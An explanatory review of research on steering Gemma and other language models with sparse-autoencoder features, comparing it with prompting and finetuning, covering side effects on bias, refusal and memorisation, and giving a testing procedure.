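In *AxBench*, a test that researchers have since argued about, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) steered Gemma 2 2B at layers 10 and 20 and Gemma 2 9B at layers 20 and 31, using 500 concepts. The concepts came from the labels of SAE features on Neuronpedia, so each one had a feature that was supposed to match it. For each concept, they used some instructions to choose the steering strength and others to test it. As in the Eiffel Tower study, a language model rated every reply from 0 to 2 for concept, fluency and instruction following, and the three ratings were combined by a harmonic mean.

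The scores for Gemma 2 9B were:

| Method | How it works | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Another model writes an instruction to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (finetuning) | Training produces a small edit to the activations | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (finetuning) | Training adds a small set of weights to the model | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | Training finds a direction that both detects and steers the concept | 0.630 | 0.401 |
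| DiffMean | The vector is the difference between average activations on two sets of texts | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | The vector comes from the feature with the matching label | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Prompting averaged 0.894 over both models and all four layers, compared with 0.543 for ReFT-r1 and 0.165 for SAE features. The gap was smaller on the 2B model, with about 0.71 for prompting and 0.16 for SAE features. An average of 0.165 means at least 83% of the SAE-steered replies got a zero on at least one of the ratings.

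Wu and colleagues also tried ignoring the labels and choosing whichever feature best detected the concept in example texts. On the 9B model this scored 0.186 and 0.143, almost the same as before.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

One explanation, which Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, is that the features that respond to a concept are often not the ones that make a model write about it. They give each feature two scores, both starting from the 20 tokens that the feature's vector promotes most. A Neuronpedia dashboard shows a shorter version of this list.

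For the input score, they take texts on which the feature is strongly active and note the token in each text where it peaks. The score is the share of those tokens that are among the 20. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral words "In my experience," with the feature turned up very high. They find whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions and compute

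P = (1 − r/V) · p

where p is the token's probability, r is its rank and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. For a token near the top of the ranking, the bracket is almost 1, so the score is roughly the probability that steering adds to the feature's best token. Computing it takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics processor.

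Feature 9508 at layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Steering with it did nothing useful at moderate strengths, and at a high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". Feature 8827 at layer 22, which promotes "hair", has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Few of the features that Arad and colleagues sampled scored high on both. High input scores were typical in the first half of the model's layers, and high output scores were typical in the last third.

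One way to select features for steering is to discard those with a low output score. On the AxBench concepts for Gemma 2 9B, features with an output score of at least 0.1 had an average steering score of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. The layer 31 score is higher than the ReFT-r1 score, and both layers' scores are about half the score for prompting.

The two- to threefold gain that Arad and colleagues describe compares their scores with the ones AxBench reported. In their own run without the filter, SAE features scored 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31, and the filter raised those scores by 86% and 21%. They used a different judge model from AxBench and possibly different instructions. They also averaged the ratings for each concept before taking the harmonic mean, which can only raise the result. The filter also makes the test easier, because the average leaves out concepts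 whose feature fails the filter.

Neuronpedia users can try a rough version of the output score with a base model. They give it the prompt "In my experience," and steer the feature at temperature 0 with a very high strength, then check whether the first new token is one the dashboard lists as promoted. If it isn't, another feature may be a better choice.

### Relabelling the features

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attribute more of the problem to the labels. They replaced descriptions written by a language model with the tags people add to their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They took posts from 11 forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and measured how often each feature was active in each post. A feature matched a tag if it was often active in posts with that tag and seldom in others. They kept tags that appeared on at least 50 posts,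 removed features with an output score below 0.001, and selected the 50 best matches.

They then clamped these features in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, at layers 17 and 32, choosing a separate strength for each feature. AxBench had also used a strength chosen for each concept, although they present this as a departure from it. With tags from several of the forums, steering scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. The paper's full title adds that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". They did outperform DiffMean, but prompting still scored higher.

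Better labels accounted for only part of the improvement. Even when Jørgensen and Hansen scored the selected features against the old Neuronpedia labels, those features did better than randomly chosen ones. The output score, which is central to Arad and colleagues' argument, made only a modest difference here.

On the concept rating alone, steering scored nearly as high as prompting, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and following instructions. Two replies show how steering loses points on these. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered with an alcohol feature answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning to drink responsibly. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. With a China feature, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That reply got 2 for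 the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

The judge also made mistakes. A feature for Spain led the model to write a code comment in Spanish, and the judge scored the output 0 for the concept.

### What remains in dispute

Both replies to AxBench show that some features steer much better than the AxBench averages, but they don't show how many concepts have such a feature. Wu and colleagues started with a list of concepts and tested the feature labeled with each one, while the later studies first removed features that looked unpromising. A user who wants one particular concept is in the same situation as in AxBench, unless they search and find a better feature. The results may also depend on the model. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same method and a public set of SAEs.

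Prompting did better in all of these comparisons, but *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) reports a task where steering often did better. The model had to write a question about a debate topic, and the steering vector had to make it a certain kind of question, such as one about evidence or alternatives. With Gemma 2 9B, steering beat a prompt on five of the seven kinds. The largest difference was for questions about the scope of a claim, where 92.5% of the steered replies were of the right kind, compared with 25.5% for the prompt. The prompt did better for questions about criteria, with 97.5% compared with 80% for steering.

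Each of these vectors combined 100 SAE features, with weights calculated from a large set of example questions. On Neuronpedia, that would be a custom vector rather than a feature with a slider. Morise also reports the best result from many steering strengths, but only a single score for the prompt. A clearer prompt might have done better on scope.

Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. They call feature steering "controlled damage" and see its value mainly in research, where it can test whether a feature has the effect its label suggests. That test is useful even if a prompt would have worked better, but the comparison matters a great deal to someone who just wants a model to write about cats.

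### Side effects

Two early studies from 2024 looked at what else changes when a feature is turned up. One of them, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering*, tested 29 bias-related features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Even at steering strengths between −5 and 5, the range that did little damage to general abilities, some features affected subjects that their labels did not mention. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration increased it by only 3.9%.

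Some of the effects were beneficial. Steering with a feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%. The tests were multiple-choice, and the results were noisy estimates from ten samples per question. In a small preliminary comparison, Anthropic found that prompts had similar off-target effects, so these effects may not be unique to feature steering.

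In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests more often. They clamped feature 22373 at the sixth layer and compared the result with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

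| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.33% | 6.03% | 68.80% | 82.50% |
| System prompt | 69.50% | 18.10% | 68.00% | 83.50% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.65% | 40.63% | 58.62% | 69.98% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.02% | 68.36% | 35.98% | 35.56% |

The steered model scored lower on benchmarks because it gave more wrong answers, and on MMLU it had a strong tendency to pick option C. O'Brien and colleagues found no case where it refused a benchmark question. Steering with a feature for Western philosophy could lower the scores even more, so the damage was not specific to safety. When the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B to refuse, its MMLU score fell from 67.95% to 59.09%.

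### The memorization study

Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, later used Neuronpedia's API to test whether steering could stop Gemma 2 9B from reciting memorised text. They asked the model for the opening lines of 40 well-known novels and measured how much of the true text appeared, in order, in each answer. They did this with 100 random configurations, each with a layer chosen from 9, 20 and 31, one of that layer's 131,072 features and a strength between −100 and 100. They also recorded the default output for every configuration.

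Recall fell sharply at all three layers when the steering strength went beyond about 50 in either direction, and no particular feature was responsible. One feature made the model replace the opening of *Harry Potter* with imitation Shakespeare, and another made it describe a foggy morning in San Francisco instead.

The model's writing also got worse. When it paraphrased 50 sentences, its score for similarity to human paraphrases fell from 33.61 without steering to 21.93 at layer 31, 17.63 at layer 20 and 13.94 at layer 9. Steering at strengths below 25 had little effect on tests of reasoning and general knowledge. Stronger steering lowered scores most at layer 9, while scores at layer 31 mostly stayed close to normal. O'Brien and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini at its sixth layer, which is also early, and this may have contributed to the large losses they found.

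Suri and colleagues conclude that steering can reduce memorization, and they recommend moderate strengths in later layers. Their results fit equally well with the explanation that any large enough disturbance stops a model from reproducing text exactly. Testing random features helps guard against mistaking this general effect for a specific one, since someone who had tested only the Shakespeare feature might have concluded that it controls memory for literature.

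### Turning an observation into a test

After seeing a promising pair of replies, a user can test the feature further with the web tool, though a short program that uses the API is more convenient. The numbers below are a reasonable minimum for testing one feature.

1. Write down what would count as success, and fix the model, source, index, method, temperature, reply length and special-token setting. Set Presence Penalty to 0.
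2. Try eight strengths on ten prompts and choose the best one (80 requests).
3. Run that strength on 30 new prompts with three seeds each (90 requests). The prompts should include subjects far from the concept, and none should come from the first ten.
4. For a prompting baseline, add a plain instruction such as "mention cats in your answer" to the same 30 prompts, with the same seeds, and keep only the default output (90 requests).
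5. For a control, pick five features at random from the same SAE and run each at the same strength on the 30 original prompts, with one seed (150 requests).
6. Mix up the replies so that the scorer can't tell which method produced them. Rate each from 0 to 2 for the concept, for fluency and for success at the task, and report the three ratings separately before combining them.

This comes to 410 requests, which takes a little under two hours at Neuronpedia's limit of 240 per hour. The default outputs from step 3 also show how often the concept appears without steering.

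The random features matter most when the goal is to remove something, such as recited text or refusals, because general damage to the output can also remove it. Random features are unlikely to make a model talk about cats, but they still show how much steering at that strength reduces fluency.

Thirty prompts give only a rough estimate of how often steering works. If it works on 24 of them, the observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 63% and 90%. Replies to the same prompt with different seeds tend to succeed or fail together, so testers should average the results for each prompt before estimating the overall rate, rather than count each seed as an extra prompt.

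None of these steps measures the loss of unrelated abilities that O'Brien and colleagues found. A user with a suitable graphics processor can test for it with EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness (lm_eval), a free program for testing language models. It can load a steered model from a file that specifies the SAE, the feature's index and the strength, then run standard benchmarks such as MMLU on it. Running the same benchmark without the steering file gives a baseline score. Multiple-choice benchmarks can miss a collapse in fluency, because the program may only compare the probabilities of fixed answers without having the model generate text.
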